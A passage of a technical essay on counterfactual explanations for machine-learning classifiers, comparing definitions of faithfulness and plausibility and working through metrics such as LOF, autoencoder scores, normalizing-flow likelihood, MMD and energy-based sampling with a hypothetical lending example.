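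The official interpretation of the US rule suggests two ways to find out what decided this case, and they can give different answers. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose four-fifths of those people live in favoured postcodes and earn about £31,000, while the rest live elsewhere and earn about £51,000. They average 35 points for income and 16 for postcode. Our applicant matches them on income but is 16 points short on postcode, so postcode is the principal reason. The lender may instead compare her with all applicants. If they earn £50,000 on average and two-fifths live in favoured postcodes, she is 15 points short on income and 8 short on postcode, so income is the principal reason.

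More formal definitions also give conflicting results. For Amgoud and Cooper, part of an applicant's record is a necessary reason for a decision if every change to that part alone would reverse the decision. Her postcode meets this condition, but her income does not, because the model would also reject her at £40,000. However, the condition is much easier for postcode to meet because it has only two values in this example. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures a feature's necessity by how often a search that can change only that feature finds a valid counterfactual. For this applicant, the search succeeds with either income or postcode, so the two features score equally.

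Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this kind of disagreement has no solution. They use almost the same example, a rejected borrower who wants to know whether low income or postcode determined the decision. For a complicated model, they say, a "true internal reason" generally does not exist, and there is no mathematically unique way to divide a decision among features. This is a serious problem for the strong form, which requires knowing what decided the case. It is less serious for the weak form, because a single query is enough to show that the model uses postcode, even though nobody can say exactly what share of the rejection was due to it.

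### Consistency with what the model has learned

The most formal reading comes from Altmeyer and colleagues, whose 2024 definition compares a counterfactual with the model's own picture of the data. The counterfactual is faithful if

x′ ∼ pθ(x|y+)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and pθ(x|y+) is the model's learned distribution for members of the target class. The formula is the definition of plausibility with the true distribution replaced by the learned one. *Counterfactual Training* restates both definitions in the same way, so that a faithful counterfactual belongs to the learned distribution with probability 1 − δ. The restatement raises the same difficulties for faithfulness as it does for plausibility.

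To apply the definition to the lender, we need to know more than its approval rule. Suppose that, according to the model, repayers earn £55,000 on average and 98 per cent live in favoured postcodes, while defaulters earn £35,000 on average and 50 per cent live in favoured postcodes. Suppose also that, within each group, incomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of £10,000 and are unrelated to postcode. With a suitable overall default rate, these assumptions produce exactly the lender's points rule.

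The densest region that holds 95 per cent of the learned repayers contains only people in favoured postcodes, with incomes between about £34,000 and £76,000. The income counterfactual falls outside this region, and the postcode counterfactual is just inside. If the real repayers are spread evenly across postcodes, a person outside the favoured areas who earns £50,000 is a plausible borrower. The income counterfactual would then be plausible but unfaithful, because it resembles the real repayers but not the learned ones.

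This reading exposes the postcode here, but not always. Another model might learn that 60 per cent of repayers and just under 3 per cent of defaulters live in favoured postcodes. A favoured postcode is again worth 20 points, and with a suitable default rate the model makes the same decision about every applicant. Yet in this model 40 per cent of repayers live outside the favoured postcodes, so the income counterfactual now counts as faithful. This happens because the definition uses only one class, while the decision depends on the contrast between the two.

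The example also conflicts with the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. That assumption requires treating both lenders alike, but using the learned distribution distinguishes between them. How to compute that distribution, and whether an ordinary classifier has one at all, are separate problems.

### Agreement with the internal computation

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) start from Altmeyer and colleagues' definition but interpret it differently. They say an image classifier learns both an internal representation of images and boundaries between classes, so a faithful counterfactual should correspond to both. Their method finds the point that represents the original image inside the classifier, moves it straight towards the boundary with the target class, and stops at a chosen distance past that boundary.

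Suppose the lender's network represents income in units of £10,000 and postcode as 0 or 1. Our applicant is at (3.5, 0), and the boundary is the line

10z₁ + 20z₂ = 50

The nearest point on the decision boundary is (3.8, 0.6). Reaching it would mean raising her income by £3,000 and moving her postcode three-fifths of the way to a favoured one. This shows how heavily the model weighs postcode, and by this standard the income counterfactual is unfaithful because it takes a different route to the boundary. But a postcode can't change by a fraction, so the nearest point doesn't describe a possible applicant.

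The internal point therefore has to be translated back into an input. Chowdhury and colleagues train a second network to turn internal points into images. When they penalised distance from the original image, this network learned to flip the classification with changes too small to see. They replaced the penalty with one that preserves relative distances, and also trained the network to produce realistic images. The classifier alone determines the internal point, but the image a user sees also depends on the second network.

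A more basic limit is that counterfactuals contain only inputs and outputs. One network might add up points as described above, while another might apply two separate rules, approving incomes of at least £30,000 in favoured postcodes and at least £50,000 elsewhere. Both make the same decision for every possible applicant, so no number of valid counterfactuals can show which computation a network uses. If faithfulness means agreement with the internal computation, a plain counterfactual can never fully establish it.

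| Reading of "faithful" | Accepts "income of £50,000"? | Accepts "favoured postcode"? |
|---|---|---|
| The counterfactual is valid | Yes | Yes |
| It changes only features that the model uses | Yes | Yes |
| It changes a necessary reason, as Amgoud and Cooper define it | No | Yes |
| It lies in the densest 95 per cent of the learned distribution | No | Yes |
| It takes the shortest internal route across the boundary | No | No |

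### The argument for the learned distribution

Altmeyer and colleagues argue that validity is not enough, because valid counterfactuals for the same input can differ widely. Their definition of faithfulness also requires the premise that an explanation should show what the model treats as typical of the target class.

The claim about variety is well supported. They attribute the variety mainly to large neural networks, whose many parameters the data do not uniquely determine, but the lender's two-feature rule also allows varied counterfactuals. Variety alone does not show that any of the valid counterfactuals is unfaithful. Wachter and colleagues saw it as a reason to give people several counterfactuals, which they thought would often be more informative than the single closest one.

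The premise about typicality is harder to defend. Wachter and colleagues wanted a counterfactual to change as little as possible, which usually leads to a borderline case. A borderline case shows what would have had to be different, while a typical one shows what the model treats as a good borrower. Someone who wants to know one can be misled by the other. The lender's most typical repayer, for example, earns £55,000 and lives in a favoured postcode. No counterfactual fits the learned distribution better, but our applicant might conclude from it that she has to move house and earn £20,000 more, when either moving or earning £15,000 more would be enough.

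Requiring counterfactuals to be typical can also hide a model's weaknesses. The almost invisible change that made a classifier label a handwritten 9 as a 7 is very useful to know about. But if the altered image is not a typical 7 for the classifier, the definition counts the counterfactual that revealed the weakness as unfaithful.

The premise is more convincing when people are deciding whether to trust a model, which Altmeyer and colleagues hope their counterfactuals will help them do. An auditor who asked to see typical approved borrowers would find favoured postcodes nearly every time and would want to know why. Typical borrowers are less useful to a customer who wants to know what would have changed her own result.

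Their conclusion that validity is too weak does not need the premise. The income counterfactual is valid but does not tell the applicant that her postcode counted against her, which is reason enough to require more than validity. But this does not establish that the additional requirement should be based on the learned distribution. Giving her both counterfactuals would also show her that the postcode mattered, and the same approach would work for the lender with the 60 per cent figure.

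### Can a true statement be unfaithful?

One might object that a counterfactual cannot be unfaithful, because it states only that the model gives a certain output for a certain input. If that statement is false, the counterfactual is invalid, and otherwise it misrepresents nothing. Wachter and colleagues claimed no more than this for counterfactuals, and warned readers not to infer that an unmentioned feature played no part.

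The usual reply is that a true statement can mislead if it is unrepresentative. Goethals and colleagues describe providers who choose whichever of many "technically correct" explanations serves their interests, as Bob did with Alice's loan. Kim and colleagues call valid counterfactuals faithful by construction, but they accept that a counterfactual does not prove a unique cause or a stable general rule.

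Their system breaks a draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones by querying the model, which suggests a way to separate the true statement from the misleading inference. The lender's statement about £50,000 would pass, but the customer's likely inference that her postcode made no difference would fail, because changing the postcode would change the decision.

They also score whole explanations by asking whether a reader could use them to predict what the model does in new situations. They tried this on models trained to play an open-world game. A language model drew five predictions from each explanation, and the researchers ran the game-playing model to see which came true. With the checking step, 46 per cent did, compared with 20 per cent for the best other method. The score is useful for comparing methods, but it is not the share of true statements in an explanation. Even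 when every statement is true, a reader can still make wrong predictions. In the lender's case, a customer who heard only about the £50,000 might reasonably take it for a general threshold. She would then be wrong about everyone in a favoured postcode who earns at least £30,000 but less than £50,000.

The objection is right about a single counterfactual taken literally, but the reply is about what people learn from the counterfactual and from how it was selected. Faithfulness is therefore partly a property of the selection. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees, since a set of true statements can convey more or less of how a model behaves.

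### The same words for different things

Some researchers use "faithful" for what most others call plausible. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) introduced C-CHVAE, a generator of "faithful counterfactuals". These are counterfactuals that are not local outliers and that connect to regions with plenty of data, close to observations that the model classifies correctly.

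They illustrate this with a hypothetical 22-year-old without a college degree. Advice to cut her credit-card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raise her savings from $200 to $600 meets both conditions, while advice to raise her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and cut her other loans from five to two meets neither. The conditions don't depend on which features the model relies on, so our lender's income counterfactual would meet them as long as the model had correctly approved enough similar people. They also use "proximity" to mean not being an outlier, whereas most papers use it to mean closeness to the original input.

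Laugel and colleagues write about explanations being faithful to the model's training data, which is again closer to plausibility. *Metrics to Ascertain the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Yücel, 2024), a thesis that Altmeyer helped supervise, returns to the general notion and defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's reasoning. This is broader than agreement with a learned distribution.

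The meaning of "plausible" varies just as much. In research on language, it usually describes an explanation that convinces people, while in research on counterfactuals it usually describes an input that could occur. Jacovi and Goldberg noted in 2020 that other authors called the first meaning "persuasiveness", and that faithfulness was also called "fidelity", "transparency" and "accountability", among other names.

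The phrase "plausible but unfaithful" means different things in different papers. For Jacovi and Goldberg, it describes a persuasive explanation that misrepresents the model. For Altmeyer and colleagues, it describes a realistic input that does not match what the model has learned. For Pawelczyk and colleagues, it is nearly a contradiction, because their definition of "faithful" already includes most of what others mean by "plausible".

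## Metrics for plausibility and where each fails

Every plausibility metric replaces the unknown true distribution of a class with a quantity calculated from a sample, such as a distance, a density estimate or another model's output. Each replacement assumes something about what members of the class look like, and when that assumption is wrong, an implausible counterfactual can get a good score.

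### Distance to real records

The simplest metric is the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real member of the target class:

min dist(x′, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are sampled members of that class. Altmeyer and colleagues credit this metric to a 2022 survey by Guidotti. It assumes that the nearest member is itself plausible. If a typing error in the lender's files has given a 22-year-old repayer 15 years of employment, a counterfactual that repeats the error is at distance 0 and gets the best possible score.

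Using several neighbours makes one bad record less important. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) takes the average distance to the q nearest records in the training data:

(1/q) Σ ‖x′ − xᵢ‖

These neighbours can belong to any class, so a record surrounded by defaulters can score as well as one surrounded by repayers.

Altmeyer and colleagues average over a whole sample of n members of the target class. This is the implausibility score:

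impl(x′) = (1/n) Σ dist(x′, xᵢ)

One plausibility score averages a counterfactual's distance to a sample of the target class, because the nearest neighbour might be an outlier. In a sample of 1,000 people who repaid their loans, one faulty record has little influence. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026), for example, still uses this score. But averaging favours counterfactuals near the middle of the class, even if nobody is there.

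Suppose the members of a class are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with nobody inside it. Every member is exactly 1 away from the centre, so the centre has an implausibility score of 1. Now take a real member. Another member at an angle θ around the circle is 2 sin(θ/2) away, and the average over all angles is

(1/2π) ∫ 2 sin(θ/2) dθ = 4/π ≈ 1.27, with θ running from 0 to 2π

A lower score is better, so the empty centre beats every real member of the class.

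Few real classes form a circle, but many consist of separate groups, and a record in the empty space between groups can again have a lower average distance than real members of the class. Imagine three equally large, tight groups of repayers at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. A record in the middle of the triangle has an average distance of 0.58 to the repayers, while a real repayer at a corner has 0.67. Average distance is convex, so it has a single lowest region and cannot have a separate low point for each group.

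The bias also appears when there is only one group but many features. In the earlier example of the 100-dimensional standard normal distribution, the centre is about 10 units from a typical draw. The difference between two independent draws has a variance of 2 in each feature, so they are typically √200 ≈ 14.1 units apart. The centre therefore gets a much better implausibility score than a typical real member.

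Distance to the nearest neighbour gives the right answer for the circle, but it too fails in 100 dimensions. The table assumes a sample of 1,000 members.

| Class | Metric (lower is better) | Centre | Typical real member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of radius 1 | Average distance | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Circle of radius 1 | Distance to nearest neighbour | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| 100-dimensional normal | Average distance | 10.0 | 14.1 |
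| 100-dimensional normal | Distance to nearest neighbour | 7.8 | 11.4 |

An average borrower may still be a reasonable target, but the bias is more serious for images. Averaging many handwritten sevens pixel by pixel gives a grey blur that nobody would write, and the blur's average distance to the sevens is smaller than a typical seven's.

### Local outlier factor

A gap of £5,000 between two incomes is large where borrowers are crowded together and small where they are few. The local outlier factor (LOF) allows for this by comparing the density around a record with the density around its neighbours. The calculation has four steps:

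1. Find the k records nearest to x′. For each of these neighbours z, find the distance from z to its own k-th nearest neighbour, called its k-distance.
2. Take the larger of two numbers, the distance from x′ to z and the k-distance of z. This is the reachability distance from x′ to z, and it stops very small gaps from dominating the result.
3. Average the reachability distances over the k neighbours. One divided by this average is the local reachability density of x′, written lrd(x′).
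4. Calculate the same density for each neighbour, and compare:

LOF(x′) = (1/k) Σ lrd(z) / lrd(x′)

A value near 1 means that the record's region is about as dense as its neighbours' regions. *ElliCE* (2026) treats values above 1 as a sign of an outlier and values below 1 as a sign of above-average local density.

Suppose five borrowers earn £30,000, £31,000, £32,000, £33,000 and £34,000, and five others earn £100,000, £110,000, £120,000, £130,000 and £140,000. With k = 2, a counterfactual with an income of £39,000 has an average reachability distance of £5,500, compared with £1,500 for each of its neighbours, so its LOF is 5,500/1,500 ≈ 3.7. A counterfactual with an income of £150,000 has an average of £20,000, compared with £15,000 for each of its neighbours, so its LOF is about 1.3. By LOF, the second counterfactual is more plausible, even though it is twice as far from the nearest borrower.

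Because the comparison is local, a group of similar faulty records can make another one look plausible. If the lender's files contain more than k similar records of 22-year-olds with 15 years of employment, another such record will have an LOF near 1. The metric also doesn't account for the target class unless it is computed only on data from that class.

Duplicates cause a different problem. If three borrowers have identical records and k = 2, each has two neighbours at distance 0, so its local density is infinite. A counterfactual that differs very slightly from them then gets an infinite LOF. Software usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the LOF enormous instead of infinite.

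This may explain some strange numbers that Wielopolski and colleagues report for HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit. For a logistic regression, the counterfactuals from their generator, PPCEF, had an average LOF of about 65 million, yet all of them met the paper's density threshold. A method that reuses feature values from real records averaged 1.10. The paper's only comment is that almost all methods had difficulty getting reasonable values on this dataset and one other.

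Papers also report LOF on different scales. *ACE* (2025) uses the scikit-learn library, which reverses the sign, so an ordinary record scores about −1. Its generator rejects any candidate that scores at or below a threshold, typically −1.5. *CONFEX* (2025) converts LOF to +1 for a plausible record and −1 for an implausible one, so a reported LOF of −1 is a bad result there but a good one in *ACE*.

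Wielopolski and colleagues also use Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random, one feature at a time, and counts how many splits it takes to separate a record from the rest. Outliers need fewer splits. The score runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and records above 0 count as normal. Because each split uses a single feature, the method can miss a rare combination of common values. On HELOC, counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method averaged 0.03, on the normal side, although none met the density threshold.

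### Autoencoder reconstruction

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. After training on real records it should rebuild similar records well and strange ones badly, so its error can serve as a measure of implausibility:

‖x′ − AE(x′)‖²

where AE(x′) is the rebuilt record. *Fair Recourse for All* uses this error with a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore inputs that someone has deliberately corrupted.

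An autoencoder trained on every class cannot show whether a record fits the target class. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a handwritten 5 that a search has turned into a supposed 3. When a general autoencoder rebuilt the altered image, the result was a clear 5. They therefore proposed two scores that also use autoencoders trained on single classes:

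IM1 = ‖x′ − AE₊(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE₀(x′)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE₊(x′) − AE(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

AE₊ was trained only on the target class, AE₀ only on the original class, and AE on all classes. ‖x′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A low IM1 means that the target-class autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual better than the original-class one. A low IM2 means that the target-class and general autoencoders reconstruct the counterfactual similarly.

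The supposed 3 had an IM1 of 1.81 and an IM2 of 0.15. A more convincing counterfactual, which turned a 5 into a 6, had 1.04 and 0.12. Both scores were lower for the more convincing image, as they should be. But the 6 still had an IM1 above 1, which means that the autoencoder for fives reconstructed it slightly better than the autoencoder for sixes did.

IM1 is a ratio of two reconstruction errors, so it shows which class fits an image better but not whether either fits well. An image with errors of 50 and 100 scores 0.5, while one with errors of 1 and 1 scores 1, which is worse, even though both autoencoders reconstructed the second image far more accurately. Mahajan and colleagues recommended reporting the numerator and denominator of each ratio separately, which would reveal such cases.

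The ratio also depends on how easy each class is to reconstruct. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) compares two counterfactuals for a handwritten 1. One is a 7 and the other is a 0, and they look about equally realistic. The 7's IM1 is twice as good, possibly because the 0 has more white pixels and so more room for reconstruction error. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) gives examples in which the less realistic counterfactuals had much better IM1 scores, while IM2 ranked them correctly.

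IM2 has a more basic weakness, because two autoencoders can produce similar reconstructions of an image that shows nothing recognisable. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that an almost completely black image had a better IM2 than a recognisable image of an 8, presumably because it contained so little to reconstruct, and that darkening images generally improves the score. Schut and colleagues dropped IM2 from their evaluation after finding that its values for junk data did not differ significantly from those for real data.

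Hvilshøj and colleagues then tested the metrics on three generators: a gradient search based on Wachter and colleagues' method, Van Looveren and Klaise's method, and their own, which uses an invertible generative network. On handwritten digits, their method produced the most realistic images and had the best average IM1 and IM2. On photographs of faces, the three average IM1 scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 1.03. The gradient search scored best, although its changes were tiny and unrealistic, and the method with the most realistic faces scored worst. A barely altered image is likely to get an IM1 near 1 on such data, since the small change has little effect on either error.

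Preprocessing matters too. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the digit images and trained new autoencoders to match, IM2 changed several-fold for the same counterfactuals:

| IM2 × 100 (lower is better) | Pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 | Pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Van Looveren and Klaise's method | 0.53 | 1.94 |
| Invertible network | 0.17 | 1.47 |

The invertible network scores better in both columns. But someone who took its score from a paper using the second scale and the other method's score from a paper using the first would conclude the opposite. This is a risk in practice, since Hvilshøj and colleagues found two papers with different pixel ranges whose IM2 scores differed by about a factor of ten. They knew of no public set of trained autoencoders that everyone could use. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) also warns in its online catalogue of metrics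 that training one autoencoder per class takes considerable resources.

### Likelihood under a density model

Another approach is to estimate the density p(x|y+) directly and calculate its value at the counterfactual. Older estimators add up simple bumps centred on the data points, or fit a few bell-shaped clusters. Wielopolski and colleagues argue that these work poorly with many features, and use a normalizing flow instead. A flow learns a series of invertible steps f₁, …, f_K that turn random noise z with a known distribution into realistic records. The log density of a record is then

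log p(x|y) = log p(z) − Σ log |det ∂fₖ/∂zₖ₋₁|

The first term is the log density of the noise that the flow would turn into x. The second corrects for how much each step stretches or squeezes the space.

As a one-dimensional example of the correction, suppose a flow turns a standard normal number z into an income of 40 + 10z thousand pounds. An income of £60,000 corresponds to z = 2, where the log density of the noise is −2.92. The map stretches the scale tenfold, so we subtract log 10 ≈ 2.30 to get the log density of the income, −5.22.

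A likelihood score assumes that the fitted model is accurate at the counterfactual, which may be far from its training data. The score can also be circular if a method uses a similar model to generate its counterfactuals. PPCEF, for example, searches for records that meet a density threshold, using the same kind of fitted flow that supplies the score. With logistic regression as the classifier, at least 99 per cent of its counterfactuals met the threshold on each of seven datasets, while no other method got above 79 per cent on any of them. But if the flow overestimates the density somewhere, PPCEF can choose implausible counterfactuals there and still score well.

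Plausibility metrics also depend on which records count as members of the target class. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 generators on 18 datasets, fits its flows to records labelled by the classifier's predictions. Its score therefore measures how well a counterfactual fits the people the model approves, whereas the formal definition of plausibility refers to the people who actually repay.

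In the best-known failure of likelihood, a model trained on photographs assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) reported this for flows, variational autoencoders and PixelCNNs. The paper also found evidence of the same effect with other pairs of datasets, including clothing and handwritten digits.

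For flows, the paper traced the difference partly to the means and variances of the two datasets. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has correctly learned that each feature of its training data is standard normal and independent of the others. Outside data with the same mean but half the standard deviation has a variance of 0.25 instead of 1. Its average log density is higher by

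½ × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 per feature

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, so the total difference in log density is 1,152. With 20 features, about as many as a typical credit dataset has, the difference is 7.5, which makes the outside data's density about 1,800 times as high. This happens even though the model in this example is perfect, because the outside data lies closer to the dense centre.

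Later work has explained more of the problem than it has solved. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) suggested reducing the number of dimensions and comparing the results with those of a simple normal distribution, but concluded that likelihood was still a poor way to detect out-of-distribution images. Nalisnick and colleagues reported that their typicality test worked in several of the hard cases. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as especially common when the out-of-distribution data is "simpler" than the training data. Le Lan and Dinh proved that density depends on how the data is represented, so a better model cannot fully solve the problem.

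These experiments compared whole datasets and did not involve counterfactuals. A generator of counterfactual images might raise their likelihood by smoothing away detail, much as darkening an image improves its IM2 score.

### Agreement with a second classifier

A tiny change that fools one classifier often fails to fool another. Hvilshøj and colleagues use this to detect unrealistic counterfactuals. They train a second classifier, which they call the oracle, and measure how often it agrees with the first:

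oracle score = share of counterfactuals c for which f(c) = o(c)

On handwritten digits, the oracle and the model being explained assigned the same class to 93 per cent of the counterfactuals from the invertible network, 73 per cent of those from the gradient search and 38 per cent of those from Van Looveren and Klaise's method.

The result depends on the oracle. When they rescaled the pixels and trained a new oracle, the gradient search's score fell from 73 to 48 per cent for the same counterfactuals, while the other two scores hardly moved. They acknowledge that a change that fools the first classifier might also fool the oracle.

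The oracle score measures whether a counterfactual is valid for more than one model. Even perfect agreement would not establish plausibility, because the oracle only assigns a class. Two lending models that have both learned to score long employment highly will both approve a 22-year-old with 15 years of it.

Hvilshøj and colleagues propose a related metric, the Label Variation Score, for data in which each input has several labels. They train a separate classifier for each label and measure how much its output changes between the original input and the counterfactual. If a counterfactual adds make-up to a face, the output for "wearing lipstick" may reasonably change, but the output for "smiling" should stay the same. The score can reveal unwanted changes only in labelled attributes.

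The trust score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures agreement with a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. Applied to a counterfactual, it is

distance to the nearest member of any other class / distance to the nearest member of the target class

after the removal of outliers from each class. A high value means that the counterfactual is much closer to the target class than to any other. Like IM1, this is a ratio, so it does not show whether the record is close to anything. If the target class lies on a circle of radius 1 and the other class on a surrounding circle of radius 3, the empty centre has a trust score of 3. The score would be the same if we made both circles a thousand times larger.

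### Measures for images

Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two images look alike, so some researchers use structural similarity instead. For two image patches a and b it is

SSIM(a, b) = (2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐb + C₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂))

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₐb is the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The first factor on the top and bottom compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Altmeyer and colleagues use structural dissimilarity as the distance in their implausibility score for images.

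Structural similarity relies on images of the same class having similar content in the same places. This is roughly true of centred digits but not of photographs, where a dog may be anywhere in the frame and face either way. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested five generators on digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Their "implausibility" score is the average similarity, so higher is better despite the name. The averages ran from 0.14 to 0.57 on digits, but on photographs all five were between −0.007 and 0.011, too close to zero to be much use for judging any generator.

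The score can also fail to reflect visible differences between digits. Altmeyer and colleagues judged by eye that one version of their own generator produced much better counterfactuals than REVISE, but REVISE had slightly better implausibility scores for both digit classifiers in their main results.

Kareem and colleagues propose another measure, Moran's I, which geographers use to test whether nearby places have similar values. Applied to an image with n pixels, it is

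I = (n/W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i and x̄ is the average pixel value. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixels i and j touch, including diagonally, and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. Smooth images score close to 1, random noise scores about 0, and patterns in which neighbouring pixels tend to have opposite values score below 0.

In one example, four generators produce counterfactuals meant to turn an image of a 7 into a 3. The original image has a Moran's I of 0.723. Three of the counterfactuals score between 0.685 and 0.728, and the fourth, which has a checkerboard pattern in one corner, scores 0.451. None of the distance-based metrics directly measures this kind of defect, and computing Moran's I requires no training data or second model.

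For the same reason, it cannot show whether an image looks like a 3, or like a digit at all. A 28-by-28-pixel image with a black left half and a white right half scores 0.94, higher than the original 7. Kareem and colleagues also tried measuring the difference in Moran's I between the original and the counterfactual, which favours generators that change very little. They present the measure as a way to filter out certain kinds of implausible image, which is a reasonable use.

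### Comparing whole sets

Some metrics compare a set of counterfactuals with a set of real members of the class. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues added maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to their earlier score. It starts from a measure of similarity between two records, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ℓ²)

The length ℓ controls how quickly similarity falls. The squared discrepancy is then

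MMD² = average k between counterfactuals + average k between real members − 2 × average k between a counterfactual and a real member

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is 0, apart from sampling error.

This solves the problem of the circle. Suppose ℓ is 0.5 and a generator puts every counterfactual at the empty centre. The counterfactuals are identical, so their average similarity to one another is 1. The average similarity is 0.207 between real members and 0.135 between the centre and a real member. MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.207 − 0.271 ≈ 0.94. MMD² would be 0 if the counterfactuals were spread around the circle as the real members are.

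MMD can also detect the fault in 100 dimensions. With ℓ = 10, the average similarity is 0.372 between two real members and 0.608 between the centre and a real member. A set of counterfactuals at the centre therefore has an MMD² of 1 + 0.372 − 1.216 ≈ 0.16, compared with 0 for a set that matches the class.

However, MMD cannot score a single explanation. The first average needs at least two counterfactuals, and without it, only the similarity to real members varies between counterfactuals. Ranking by this similarity is the same as ranking by a simple density estimate. In 100 dimensions, the centre would again score higher, at 0.608 against 0.372 for a typical real member. MMD detects the fault in a whole set because the counterfactuals are too similar to one another, which a single counterfactual cannot show. One impossible record among a thousand good ones would also barely change the MMD.

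The choice of ℓ also matters. Altmeyer and colleagues used 0.5 for all their datasets. In the 100-dimensional example, two typical members are 14.1 apart, so ℓ = 0.5 gives them a similarity of about e⁻⁴⁰⁰. All three averages would be almost exactly 0 for any two widely scattered sets, even sets from quite different distributions.

The paper's results show both the value of MMD and its limits. On a dataset of concentric circles, the paper's training method reduced the average-distance score by 59 per cent compared with conventional training. This result alone does not show whether the counterfactuals had moved towards the right circle or towards an empty centre. MMD fell by 94 per cent, which is good evidence that they had moved towards the circle. On handwritten digits, MMD rose by 70 per cent with a standard error of 218 percentage points, so it gave no useful information. A value of ℓ too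 small for images with 784 pixels may be part of the reason.

Researchers who work with images also use the Fréchet Inception Distance, which passes both sets through a neural network and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Sets with the same means and covariances get a perfect score even if they have different shapes. If we applied the formula directly to points on a circle, a round cloud that filled the middle could match them perfectly. Hvilshøj and colleagues, who used features from a smaller network than the standard one, found that the distance ranked their three generators sensibly on faces. On digits, it gave the gradient search a better score than the invertible network, although the gradient search's images were less realistic.

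Neither MMD nor the Fréchet distance depends on which person received which counterfactual. If a lender shuffled its explanations and sent each applicant someone else's, neither score would change.

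## Metrics for faithfulness and where each fails

Faithfulness is hard to measure because developers train an ordinary classifier to tell classes apart, not to describe what the members of a class look like. The most developed metric derives such a description by reinterpreting the classifier's raw scores. Even so, faithfulness should be easier to measure than plausibility, since a model's owner can inspect and query it at will, while a plausibility metric has to estimate the unknown distribution of real people or images.

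### Reading a classifier as a density

A classifier computes a logit f_y(x) for each class y and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(y|x) = exp f_y(x) / Σₖ exp f_k(x)

where the sum runs over all classes. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed that the same logits also define a joint density over inputs and classes:

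pθ(x, y) = exp f_y(x) / Z

Z is one number, the same for every input and class, that makes the total probability 1. Dividing this joint density by its sum over the classes cancels Z and gives back the softmax formula, so the new reading is consistent with the old one. If we fix the class at the target, we get

pθ(x|y+) ∝ exp f₊(x)

where f₊ is the target-class logit. The energy of an input is −f₊(x), so low energy means high density. Altmeyer and colleagues use this density as the learned distribution in their definition of faithfulness.

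For most networks, nobody can compute the normalizing constant Z because it is an integral over every possible input, but comparing the densities of two inputs doesn't require it. If the target logit is 5 at input A and 2 at input B, the model's implied density is e³ ≈ 20 times as high at A as at B.

### Sampling from the learned distribution

To measure how far a counterfactual lies from the learned distribution, Altmeyer and colleagues draw samples from it by Langevin sampling:

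1. Start from a random input.
2. Compute the gradient of the energy, which is the direction in which the energy rises fastest.
3. Take a step in the opposite direction and add random noise.
4. Repeat many times, and keep the final input as one sample.

In symbols, each step is

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) ∇ₓE(xⱼ|y+) + ε rⱼ

where E is the energy, ε sets the step size and rⱼ is standard normal noise. Without the noise, every walk would run downhill and stop at a low point of the energy. With noise in this proportion, the walk visits each region about as often as its density warrants. The match becomes exact only as ε shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows without limit.

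Suppose a lender's model uses only income and has learned a normal distribution for repayers' incomes, with a mean of £55,000 and a standard deviation of £10,000. In thousands of pounds, the energy is (x − 55)²/200 and its gradient is (x − 55)/100. A walk that starts at £20,000 with ε = 5 moves up by about £4,400 on its first step, plus noise with a standard deviation of £5,000. After many steps, the incomes scatter around £55,000 with a standard deviation of about £10,300, slightly more than the learned £10,000 because the steps have a finite size.

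Altmeyer and colleagues print this update with the energy where its gradient should be, but the energy is a single number and cannot give a direction. They also omit the minus sign from the definition of energy in their appendix. Both look like slips, but anyone who implements the sampler from the paper has to correct them.

The unfaithfulness score is the average distance from the counterfactual to n such samples x̂ᵢ:

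unfaith(x′) = (1/n) Σ dist(x′, x̂ᵢ)

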